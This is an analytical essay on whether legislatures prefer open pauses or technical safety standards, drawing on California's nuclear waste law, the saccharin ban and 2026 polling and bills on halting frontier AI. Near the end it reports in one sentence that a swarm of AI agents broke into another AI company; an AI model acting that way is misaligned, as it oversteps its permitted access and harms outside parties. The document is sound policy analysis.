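*California's Proposition 15*, an analysis of the result by the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric, concluded that voters had found the measure too drastic. The campaign against it had stressed the consequences of closing existing plants and giving up the nuclear option, including higher costs and lost jobs. The company is a good source on what its side told voters, but its explanation of why they voted no deserves more caution, because the supporters' campaign also had much less money and, by the company's account, was badly run.

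### Three bills, six days before the vote

On 2 June, the legislature enacted three bills of its own, and Governor Jerry Brown signed them. One barred new nuclear plants that needed their used fuel reprocessed (chemically separated for reuse) until the federal government had approved a technology for it. Another barred all new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste. The third held up new plants until a state commission had studied whether to build reactors underground or cover them with earth.

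| | Proposition 15 | The 1976 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Voters | Legislature and governor |
| What had to be shown | Safe reactors, safe waste storage, full compensation | Approved technology for reprocessing and waste disposal |
| Who would make the finding | Legislature, by a two-thirds vote | State energy commission, subject to the legislature's objection |
| Existing plants | Reduced output, then closure | Exempt |

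Most utilities supported the bills, hoping to ward off Proposition 15, according to San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*, a guide to one company's records. The law professor Dan Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, also says the bills were an attempt to blunt Proposition 15's appeal. The bills would not have taken effect if Proposition 15 had passed. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* suggested that they may have persuaded undecided voters that the harsher Proposition 15 was premature.

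So a legislature did pass a halt by standard, with the support of most of the companies it would restrict. But those companies were comparing it with Proposition 15, which was worse for them. Without the proposition on the ballot, they would have had little reason to support the bills, and legislators might never have taken up the subject. In terms of the earlier payoff model, doing nothing also carried a risk here.

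### What the two votes can and cannot be compared on

Proposition 15, which lost, and the measure that won were both technical standards rather than plain bans. Both allowed new nuclear plants only after someone had shown that a condition on safety or waste was met, and Proposition 15 went into more technical detail. They also differed in severity, in their treatment of existing plants and in who voted on them, so nobody can attribute the different results to wording.

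California came closest to an explicit pause in 1972, when voters rejected a measure that would have stopped nuclear construction for five years. That measure also contained many other pollution controls, so it too is a poor comparison. Still, voters heavily rejected both a fixed moratorium and a set of safety conditions within four years, so the results don't suggest that they prefer conditions.

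Proposition 15 shows that opponents can strip away the protection that technical wording might offer. Its text never said that California would close its nuclear plants, but the opposing campaign had the money to say so repeatedly. A challenger can use advertising in the same way to repair Arnold's chain of traceability, by linking a policy to its costs after they arrive. The opponents of Proposition 15 made that link before the vote.

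The measure may have failed because of the harm to existing plants, but voters in Oregon and Colorado also rejected nearly identical initiatives that November that exempted existing plants. Oregon's voters approved a condition on waste disposal in 1980, the year after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. The accident seems to have changed more minds in Oregon than the exemption had.

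California's legislators also chose an issue that worried people. Hensler and Hensler (1979), in *Evaluating nuclear power*, surveyed more than 1,000 adults twice about Proposition 15. Most knew very little about nuclear plants. The belief most closely linked to their opinion of nuclear power was how likely radioactive waste was to harm future generations. A law about waste let legislators respond to that fear without taking a position on whether the reactors were safe.

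### How the waste condition works

The waste condition, *Cal. Public Resources Code § 25524.2*, bars a new nuclear plant until the state energy commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" exists for permanently disposing of high-level waste and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission can make this finding before a disposal site opens. Until it does, it may accept and work on an application, but it may not issue a certificate, and the company may not begin permanent construction.

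If the commission ever makes the finding, it must report to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days. Either house can reject the finding by a majority vote and send it back. If the commission reaches the same conclusion again, another 100 days must pass, and both houses would have to pass a statute to stop the finding from taking effect. The halt therefore continues without any action by legislators unless the commission makes the finding, and even then they can delay its end fairly easily.

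This arrangement delegates less to the state commission than it first appears to, because the commission's finding depends on what the federal government does about the waste. In Tarlock's account, the laws put the burden on the federal government to prove that waste management was safe. A state legislator could thus vote for the condition, say that new plants were welcome once the federal government had dealt with the waste, and leave federal officials to answer for the delay.

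Specialists could see at the time that the delay would be long, because commercial reprocessing was still being planned. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* pointed out in 1976 that the new laws could stop further nuclear expansion, which was a goal of some of Proposition 15's supporters. Most utilities supported the laws anyway.

The law exempts by name two reactors at Diablo Canyon, owned by Pacific Gas and Electric, and two at San Onofre in southern California. This removed the main argument against Proposition 15, since no customer would lose electricity from a working plant and no utility would have to abandon a nearly finished one. Whatever the legislators' reasons, the exemption limited the immediate loss to companies planning new reactors.

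### The first company to lose a plant

San Diego Gas and Electric, one of those companies, had bought desert land in 1975 for a plant called Sundesert, with two reactors. It filed its proposal in February 1976, less than four months before the new laws. The energy commission gave preliminary approval in December 1977 to a plant half that size. The next month, the commission reported that nobody had solved the waste problem and urged the legislature not to make an exception.

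The company and its allies had already turned to the legislature. The Senate voted 21–10 in January 1978 to exempt Sundesert, but an Assembly committee refused by nine votes to four, which ended the project, as Hutchison reported in *California may drop nuclear-power plans* (1978). Supporters had argued in a *Statement in Support of the Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant* (1978) that an exemption would only carry out the wishes voters had shown by defeating Proposition 15. But some people may have voted no because the milder laws were already in place. Senator Alfred Alquist tried to give voters the choice of exempting projects already filed with the commission, but his measure failed to qualify for the ballot, according to the state's record of the attempt, *Nuclear Generation Of Electric Power* (1978).

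Fiorina's theory predicts that an organised loser will know whom to approach, and Sundesert's backers did. The decision returned to legislators in less than two years despite the condition, and some had to vote openly on a particular plant. But the condition gave the plant's opponents an advantage, because a single committee could now stop Sundesert by declining to act, whereas under an ordinary licensing law they would have needed a majority to stop it. Critics also doubted that the sponsors could afford the plant, so it might have failed even with an exemption.

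### A safety law upheld as an economic one

Federal law gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control over radiation safety, and states may not set competing rules. A federal district court struck down California's waste condition in March 1979 because it intruded on that federal authority, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Pacific Legal Found. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Dev. Comm'n* (1979).

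When Pacific Gas and Electric's own challenge reached the US Supreme Court in 1983, all nine justices upheld the condition. The Court agreed that states could not regulate nuclear safety, but states had always decided how much electricity they needed, what kinds of plant to allow and what customers should pay. The Court accepted that California was acting on an economic worry, because nobody could know what a nuclear plant would eventually cost without a permanent way to dispose of its waste.

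Tarlock approved of the result but called the reasoning a fiction, because in practice the cost of dangerous waste can't be separated from its danger. He thought the ruling gave other states a "draftsman's roadmap" for avoiding federal control. Two of the justices would have let states consider the safety of waste as well as its cost.

The form of the halt did matter here. Under the Court's reasoning, a statute that banned new reactors because they were dangerous would have been invalid, so California's halt survived because it had a different official purpose. That is evidence about courts and federal power, but it doesn't show whether voters are more willing to accept a halt when it has a technical label.

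### Fifty years of failed repeals

The federal government was supposed to start taking used fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a permanent disposal site, but the programme has had persistent legal, technical and managerial problems. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis for California's state senators, confirms that the energy commission has never made the finding that would lift the halt.

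Several legislators have tried to lift California's nuclear ban. In April 2007 an Assembly committee rejected a repeal by four votes to two, while several members who had expressed concern about lifting the ban were at other hearings. The group that led the opposition gave this account in Nuclear Monitor (2007). Another repeal died in committee in 2008, and proposals to exempt small reactors never reached a vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* (2025). In 2024 a committee held back a bill that would only have ordered a study of small reactors.

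Two more bills followed in 2026. One would have exempted reactors of 20 megawatts or less, and the other, AB 2647, would have exempted designs that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed since 2005. *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, Christie's article for the Sierra Club, which opposed both bills, recounts that a committee killed the first in April. The legislator who introduced AB 2647 then replaced its exemption with an order for a study.

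AB 2647 passed its first two committees in that form by 11–1 and 16–0, as the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2647* (2026) records. The governor signed it on 30 September, but the halt remains in force. The law requires a comprehensive assessment of the potential for new nuclear plants, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026).

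These votes resemble the agenda limitation that Weaver described. Bills to lift the halt die in committee, so most legislators have never had to take a position on new reactors in a recorded vote. Many could agree to study the question because that didn't commit them to an answer.

Penn (2026) reported in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that state lawmakers now worry much less about used fuel and more about reaching 100% clean electricity by 2045. The statute still makes the halt depend on waste, though many of the people who could repeal it no longer consider waste the main issue.

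But the halt may have lasted partly because it prevented little construction. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, including in states with no such law, because reactors had become slow and expensive to build. Ryan Pickering, an advocate of nuclear power, told the Washington Examiner that he did not think nuclear energy had "been good enough until now". If few companies wanted to build in California, few had reason to spend money on repeal. The present interest in small reactors and clean power will put more pressure on the law than it faced for most of the previous 50 years.

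### Saccharin

Saccharin raised the opposite problem, because millions of people were already using it.

The federal Food Additives Amendment of 1958 requires new food additives to be shown to be safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it. Representative James Delaney of New York secured a clause under which no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it. The Delaney Clause applies regardless of the dose or of any benefits that might outweigh the risk.

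This gave the FDA much less discretion than a vague instruction to protect health. Congress had made the hard choice itself, but before anyone knew which products it would remove. In 1958, members could vote to protect people from cancer without voting to ban any particular product their constituents used.

In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin in food and drink. Canadian researchers had found bladder tumours in rats that ate very large amounts, equivalent to a person drinking hundreds of cans of diet soda a day. Under the Delaney Clause, the size of the dose made no legal difference. The agency proposed letting shops sell saccharin on its own as a medicine if its makers could prove a medical benefit.

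Saccharin was by then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. The government had banned its main rival, cyclamate, in 1969. Many diabetics and dieters wrote to Congress, and the diet food industry bought advertisements that ridiculed the rat study.

In November Congress passed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act, which barred the FDA for 18 months from banning saccharin, ordered more research and required a cancer warning on products containing it. Congress renewed the suspension repeatedly, and the FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991. By 2000, scientists had concluded that the tumours arose through a process in rats that probably did not apply to people. The government took saccharin off its list of suspected causes of cancer, and Congress ended the requirement for warning labels. Consumers had been right about saccharin, but neither they nor Congress had the evidence to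 know it in 1977.

Members of Congress had passed the law that forced the FDA to act, yet they could present themselves as rescuing the public from the agency. Fiorina had described this kind of constituent service the same year, but here Congress performed it for the whole country. The saccharin law also left the Delaney Clause, whose principle was popular, in place and suspended only its most unpopular application.

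Delegation may well have protected the members who had voted in 1958 from blame, though many of them had left Congress anyway. The ban itself was still exposed, because people who were angry with the FDA demanded that Congress overrule it, and Congress had no reason to refuse.

Something similar had happened with cars. To meet a federal safety standard, manufacturers fitted 1974 models with an "interlock", which kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in October 1974 Congress barred the regulator from requiring it.

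### Who lost something they already had

In each of these cases, a public body applied a safety standard under a statute. But the halts lasted for very different lengths of time, so the use of a standard cannot explain why some survived. A better explanation is who bore the loss and what they had before.

| Measure | Who felt the loss | What they already had | When they felt it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
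| California's nuclear laws, 1976 | Utilities with plans for new plants | Existing plants, which the laws exempted | Over years, if at all | Still in force |
| Cyclamate ban, 1969 | Dieters, diabetics, manufacturers | The product, and saccharin as a substitute | Within months | Still in force |
| Proposed saccharin ban, 1977 | Dieters, diabetics, manufacturers | The product, with no substitute | They expected it within months | Congress suspended it before it began |
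| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 models | Buyers of new cars | Cars that started without it | On every trip | Congress ended it after about a year |

Californians can't identify a reactor that would have been built, or know how much it would have changed their electricity bills. The state could also buy power from elsewhere, including a nuclear plant in Arizona that Californian utilities partly own. By contrast, a driver whose car would not start knew at once what was wrong and that the government was responsible. This difference fits both traceability and negativity bias.

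California treated its existing nuclear plants similarly. Diablo Canyon produces between 8% and 9% of the state's electricity, and its owner had agreed to close it by 2025. In 2022 the legislature allowed it to run for up to five more years, because closing it would have removed electricity that people were using. Legislators still would not permit a new reactor. Military base closures prompted the same protectiveness toward existing jobs, and Southern California's drivers kept their cars even as the Clean Air Act's deadlines passed.

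People sometimes give up a technology or product they already use. Sacramento's publicly owned utility shut its Rancho Seco nuclear plant in 1989 after a local referendum, but the plant had been unreliable and expensive. The cyclamate ban took a familiar product from many of the consumers who later defended saccharin. The most likely reason it lasted is that they could switch to saccharin, whereas a saccharin ban would have left them with no substitute. So a halt on something people already use can survive if they have an acceptable replacement.

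These few cases can't establish a rule. They are well known partly because their outcomes were dramatic, and a fair test would also include the many standards that removed a product without protest. The stakes also differed, and voters may tolerate a larger loss to prevent a reactor accident than to prevent a cancer risk shown only in rats. The cases are consistent with the modest claim that a halt is more likely to last if it stops something new, spares what people already use and leaves them a substitute. California's law met all three conditions, and for most of its history demand for what it stopped was also weak. None of these cases shows how long a halt would last against a fast-growing industry with customers waiting for its next product.

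## What the theory predicts for an AI halt

Applying the payoff model to an AI halt requires knowing how much credit and blame legislators would get if they ordered a pause themselves, and how much of each would remain if an agency ordered it instead. Nobody has measured this, but polls and campaign spending from 2026 give some idea of who would be pleased, who would be angry, and how much the angry could do about it.

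### Who would notice a halt

Both sample clauses forbid training new frontier models. Neither would take away a model that people already use, so ordinary users would mostly lose improvements they haven't seen yet. They would be more like the Californians whose state stopped approving new reactors than the drivers whose cars wouldn't start. They would have more to complain about if AI companies, with no new models to sell, raised their prices.

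Workers might either thank or blame legislators for a halt. Seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quoted a truck driver in rural Minnesota who could already picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. People like him might thank a legislator for a halt, at least until they realized that existing models could still replace them. Employees of AI companies and the people who build data centers would lose income much sooner.

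Legislators who vote for a halt are likelier to get credit from people who live near data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. In September 72% of Americans said they would oppose a new data center in their community, up from 65% in March, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). But companies would still want data centers to run the models they already have, and legislators might lose that credit when construction continued.

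Investors would react first. Share prices reflect what investors expect. If they expected the agency to refuse every application, prices would fall the day Congress voted for the standard, and anyone could connect the fall to the vote. If they expected a lenient agency, prices would fall only when it first refused a certificate. A standard therefore protects legislators from investors' anger only if investors don't expect the halt.

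Legislators would get much of their credit from people who fear a catastrophe. In September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. An open pause would give these people what they wanted. They might be less grateful for a standard, since they could suspect that the agency would approve everyone.

### What voters say they want

The standard is more popular than a halt in polls. Quinnipiac University's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards. The same month, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and to permanently ban "superintelligence", AI that surpasses human abilities. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported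 it, including 63% of Republicans. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, had found almost as much support for an immediate one.

| Survey | Proposal | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Companies must meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% | 9% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
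| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause on development until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds | – |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30% | – |

The gap between 86% and 68% fits the idea that people are less likely to support a halt when it is called one. It could also come from the different samples or from the extra ban on superintelligence. The 86% were agreeing to slower development, which is less than a halt. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who support a safety standard may therefore feel misled if it halts frontier AI development.

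The Future of Life Institute's question is more informative on this point because it described an affirmative safety requirement and openly called it a pause, and most respondents still said yes. None of these surveys asked half its sample about an explicit pause and the other half about a standard with identical consequences, which would isolate the effect of the wording.

Support also has to be strong enough to change votes. Suppose 100 voters split 68 to 25 on an open pause, and one supporter in twenty would switch to a candidate who voted for it. The candidate gains 3.4 votes. To cancel that gain, about one opponent in seven would have to switch away, 2.7 times the rate among supporters. For a standard with 86 supporters and 9 opponents, nearly half of the opponents would have to switch. Ordinary negativity bias might not overcome the first margin and almost certainly wouldn't overcome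 the second.

This arithmetic makes both proposals look better than they should, because the people surveyed had not yet seen a campaign about lost jobs or felt any of the costs. Still, there are votes to win. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites a poll in which 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. Neither party has secured these votes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

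Voters seem willing to let a public body make the decision. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged policies with randomly varied features. Respondents preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and government authority over private authority. This supports the standard, but it also suggests that voters would accept a halt that the legislature ordered itself.

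### What the industry's money can do

AI companies are the kind of organised losers Fiorina had in mind. In 2026 some of them had large sums to spend on elections through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that the industry's super PACs aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

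The industry was not united, however. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traced the money of two rival networks. OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which says it wants tighter rules. Together the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one New York congressional candidate, Alex Bores.

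Bores lost his race in June. He had written an AI regulation bill as a state legislator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The bill did not call for a pause, but the industry's opponents of regulation still made him their main target. That gives legislators little reason to hope that technical wording will keep the companies quiet.

The money had much less effect in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers thought the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future still had $34 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed had lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's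 anti-regulatory efforts".

That verdict comes from an interested party, and Republicans lost control of both chambers that year, so many of these candidates might have lost anyway. Bores's defeat doesn't prove that the money works either, since both sides spent heavily and a primary depends on many things. But even without proof, the possibility of facing several million dollars in hostile advertising raises the blame a cautious legislator expects, especially in a primary, where fewer people vote.

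### Three possible balances of credit and blame

In the table below, an open pause earns 10 units of credit, and a legislator who delegates keeps 70% of it, as in the earlier example. The table compares forgiving voters, who leave the delegator with 40% of the blame (β = 0.4), with unforgiving voters, who leave 95% (β = 0.95). All the numbers are illustrative.

| Balance | Blame for an open pause | Payoff from open pause | Payoff from standard, β = 0.4 | Payoff from standard, β = 0.95 | Prediction |
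|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame far exceeds credit | 25 | −15 | −3 | −16.75 | Nothing passes |
| Blame moderately exceeds credit | 14 | −4 | 1.4 | −6.3 | Only a standard passes, and only if voters are forgiving |
| Credit clearly exceeds blame | 4 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.2 | Legislators prefer an open pause |

So the theory predicts that a standard will succeed where a pause fails only if blame moderately exceeds credit and voters are fairly forgiving. That combination seems unlikely for a heavily reported halt.

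But members of one legislature can face different balances. A representative whose district is fighting a data center may gain from an open pause, while one whose district depends on AI companies may lose from any halt. Suppose that 40 of 100 members would vote for either measure, 25 would vote only for the standard and 35 would oppose both. The pause would fail with 40 votes, and the standard would pass with 65. So the choice of a standard over a pause can decide whether a measure passes even if only a quarter of the members fit the theory.

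Taken at face value, the polls most closely match the case where credit exceeds blame. If so, fear of voters is a poor explanation for the lack of a halt. Another possible explanation is that President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and both kinds of halt would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) also reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

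The two theories of delegation also make different predictions when the president is hostile. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, while Trump will control the executive branch. Trump's appointees would be ideal if Democrats mainly wanted somebody else to blame, but Democrats who wanted AI development to stop should prefer an open pause, which would leave those appointees less discretion.

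### When the industry asks to go slower

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay with a plan for slowing, or "pacing", the development of advanced AI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes its main proposals. Leading companies would give independent evaluators the same continuing access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. With the government's help, the companies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The essay also proposed agreements with other countries, the hardest of which would set a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

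Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI called that "a great idea", promised to do the same, and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. Other industry leaders, including Elon Musk, said in those weeks that development needed to slow down.

Statements like these could reduce the blame for a halt (*c* in the model). A legislator accused of wrecking an industry can reply that its own leaders asked for restraint. The companies also face the same kind of problem as members of Congress with unneeded bases. Each would lose ground by slowing down alone but might accept a rule that also bound its rivals. Amodei's proposals depend on such cooperation. A law that stopped every company would solve this problem, and the companies that wanted it would have less reason to punish the legislators who passed it.

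This cover has limits. Amodei and Altman asked for a slower pace and common standards, not a halt, and a company that supports those measures may spend millions to oppose a halt. Voters may also give little weight to what the two men say. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A legislator who cited Amodei to defend a halt would invite the same complaint.

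The industry's new caution also gave politicians a reason to do nothing. On 29 September Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would police themselves through voluntary measures, such as outside safety assessments, instead of new federal rules. Legislators who want to avoid the subject can now say somebody is already dealing with it.

### The China reply

The most common objection to a halt is that China would take the lead. Trump gives this as a reason for opposing a slowdown, and an opponent could easily put it in an advertisement. It would add to the blame under either clause, since Chinese developers would gain the same time whether a ban or a missing certificate had stopped American ones. A supporter of the standard has a slightly better answer, which is that American companies can start again as soon as they show their models are safe.

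How much voters care about competing with China depends on how pollsters ask. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. In the survey that Ortutay and Sanders reported, slightly fewer than half called competing with China an extremely or very important priority, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. When a question makes people choose, few choose speed. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports a similar split, with 81% choosing safety and 14% choosing staying at the forefront of innovation. So the China argument probably wouldn't turn most voters against a halt today, though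 it might do so quickly if a Chinese company released the world's best model while American companies were waiting for permission.

The disagreement over the merits of a halt is partly about the size of the American lead. A halt shorter than the time China needs to catch up would shrink the lead without ending it. A five-year pause is much harder to defend on that basis. Amodei argued in September that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one would give up little strategic advantage. He set a stricter condition for an actual pause, which would have to be verifiable, "truly global" and include China, and he thought this unlikely. In the meantime he wanted to slow China by restricting exports of advanced chips, improving security at the laboratories and preventing "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

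### Pauses with conditions

AI safety researchers had argued about open and conditional halts well before Congress took an interest. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. That September, Anthropic adopted the first "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold back if its safeguards fall behind.

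Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in October 2023 that such policies were "pauses done right". Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of what would have to be true before development could resume. Hubinger advised writing that condition into the policy and then pressing governments to enforce it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also argued the same month that people who think AI is dangerous and people who doubt it won't agree to stop today. But both could agree to stop if tests reveal a dangerous ability that nobody can yet control, because the doubters don't expect this to happen soon. He thought this broader agreement would make well-designed regulation easier to achieve.

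This argument for the conditional route differs from the one about blame and is more respectable, because nobody has to hide anything from voters. Each side backs its own forecast, much as in Fiorina's account of vague laws. But the bargain works only if a safe model could pass the test. If nobody knows how to prove that any model is safe, as Cotra suggests, the doubters will get a halt even if they were right to doubt the danger, and the well-informed ones will refuse the deal.

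Critics of the 2023 policies mostly thought they were too weak. Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, objected that the policies left companies to judge themselves and, unlike risk management in other industries, did not say how much risk was acceptable. Campos worried that governments would accept these promises instead of regulating. Supporters replied that voluntary policies would give legislators something concrete to copy.

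Both sides can cite later events. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop, as critics of voluntary promises expected. But the failure of a promise that a company can rewrite is also an argument for putting the condition into law. Supporters of an open halt adopted a condition of their own in October 2025, when a Future of Life Institute statement asked for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with required technical testing of frontier models.

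### If opponents call the standard a ban

An opponent who understands the safety requirement can tell voters that it would stop AI. The campaign against Proposition 15 used this tactic successfully in California, and Leading the Future could afford to try it nationally. The damage would depend on what voters think of a halt. If support fell from Quinnipiac's 86% to the roughly two-thirds who backed an explicit pause, the standard would still be popular. Exposing the halt defeats a standard only when the halt is unpopular, which is also the only situation in which supporters needed to hide it.

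Donors can also punish a legislator for supporting a halt, even if voters never trace the halt back to that legislator's vote. Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose advertisements in 2024 seldom mentioned cryptocurrency and instead attacked candidates over whatever would hurt them most.

### The agency's own fear of blame

Officials who receive a hard decision also have reputations to protect, which could make them more cautious or more permissive. Economists have long argued that the FDA errs towards caution. If it approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and the official who approved it has to explain why. If it delays a good drug, the patients who die without it rarely learn that it could have saved them. In 1962, President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide,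 a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. An AI agency with the same incentives would set a very demanding standard.

But the companies that an AI agency turned away would know what they had lost and could complain to the White House, which appoints the agency's head. An official who expects to be fired this year for refusing a certificate may worry less about a disaster that might come in three years, under a successor.

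An agency can in turn shift the blame to others. The FAA lets authorised Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised both the company and the agency, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules for this arrangement. An AI agency short of experts could similarly rely on evaluators the developers chose, and say after an accident that it had followed the accepted procedure.

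A frightened official might find it safest to decide nothing and ask for more studies. That would prolong the halt if the statute itself prohibited development, but would let development continue if the agency had to issue a rule first.

### Voting for a standard that nobody expects to bite

The payoff model has so far assumed that legislators know the standard will cause a halt, but many might vote for it because they think it won't. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat who is helping to launch a House caucus on AI safety, calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a "false choice" and wants guardrails that let innovation thrive. A member with that view could support a safety requirement and be dismayed if it stopped the industry.

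Let *q* be the chance, in a legislator's opinion, that the agency will really refuse everyone. The expected payoff from the standard is then

α*b* − *q*β*c*.

When blame moderately exceeds credit (*b* = 10, *c* = 14) and voters are unforgiving (β = 0.95), a certain halt gives the legislator a payoff of −6.3, so the standard fails. If the legislator puts the chance of a halt, *q*, at one in five, the expected blame falls from 13.3 to about 2.7 and the payoff rises to about 4.3. The standard is worth supporting as long as *q* is below roughly 53%.

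So a standard could pass more easily than a pause even if delegation shifted almost no blame. This may be the better explanation of the standard's appeal, and it is a problem for people who want a halt, because the votes come from members who don't expect the standard to produce one. If the agency then refused every certificate, those members would face the full −6.3 and have every reason to overrule it, as Congress did with saccharin. Supporters of a halt can find out beforehand how many such votes they have by proposing an amendment that would stop training on the first day. Members who support the standard only without that amendment are probably counting on a weak agency.

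### Blame for doing nothing

All of this changes after a disaster. A bill to strengthen American drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Legislators could no longer ignore the bill, and the next year Congress passed it with a new requirement that manufacturers show a drug to be safe before selling it.

Suppose an AI accident raised the blame for inaction in the model to 20. Doing nothing would then be the worst choice, at −20, even in the table's worst case, where an open pause brings blame of 25. If voters were forgiving, the standard would be the best choice, at −3. If they were unforgiving, the open pause would be better, at −15 compared with −16.75 for the standard, because choosing the standard would reduce the legislator's credit by more than it reduced the blame.

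A legislator could act beforehand to avoid this blame, but the electoral incentive to do so is weakest for the worst disasters. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that researchers like him "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. If that happened, no voters would be left to punish anyone. Politicians come under pressure from smaller events that people survive and remember. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which increased the pressure on Trump to abandon his hands-off approach.

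## How open pauses and safety standards have fared in legislatures since 2025

By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither an open pause on AI development nor an affirmative safety requirement. Members had proposed a pause and several weaker measures, most of them after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Unfinished bills expire with the present Congress on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

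| Federal proposal | What it could stop | Who would decide | Openly a pause or ban? | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI until rules exist | Congress, then a new department | Yes, both | Unveiled in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | A developer's work on a dangerous model, for up to 90 days at a time | Commerce secretary | No | In committee since July 2026 |
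| AI Kill Switch Act | A model that could cause catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security | No | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The release of an unsafe model | The government, subject to the courts | No | Still under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The release of a model whose developer refuses testing | Energy Department | No | Introduced in 2025, no floor vote |
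| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading data centers | Congress | Yes | Announced in March 2026 |

Only the first of these would certainly halt frontier AI development. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act could stop particular models in an emergency. The Senate draft would let the government keep a model off the market, but the developer could still train the next one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would mostly produce information. A data center moratorium would slow training over several years by limiting the supply of computers.

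None of the bills is quite the sample safety requirement. The closest is the one that also calls itself a ban.

### A ban, and a pause until there are rules

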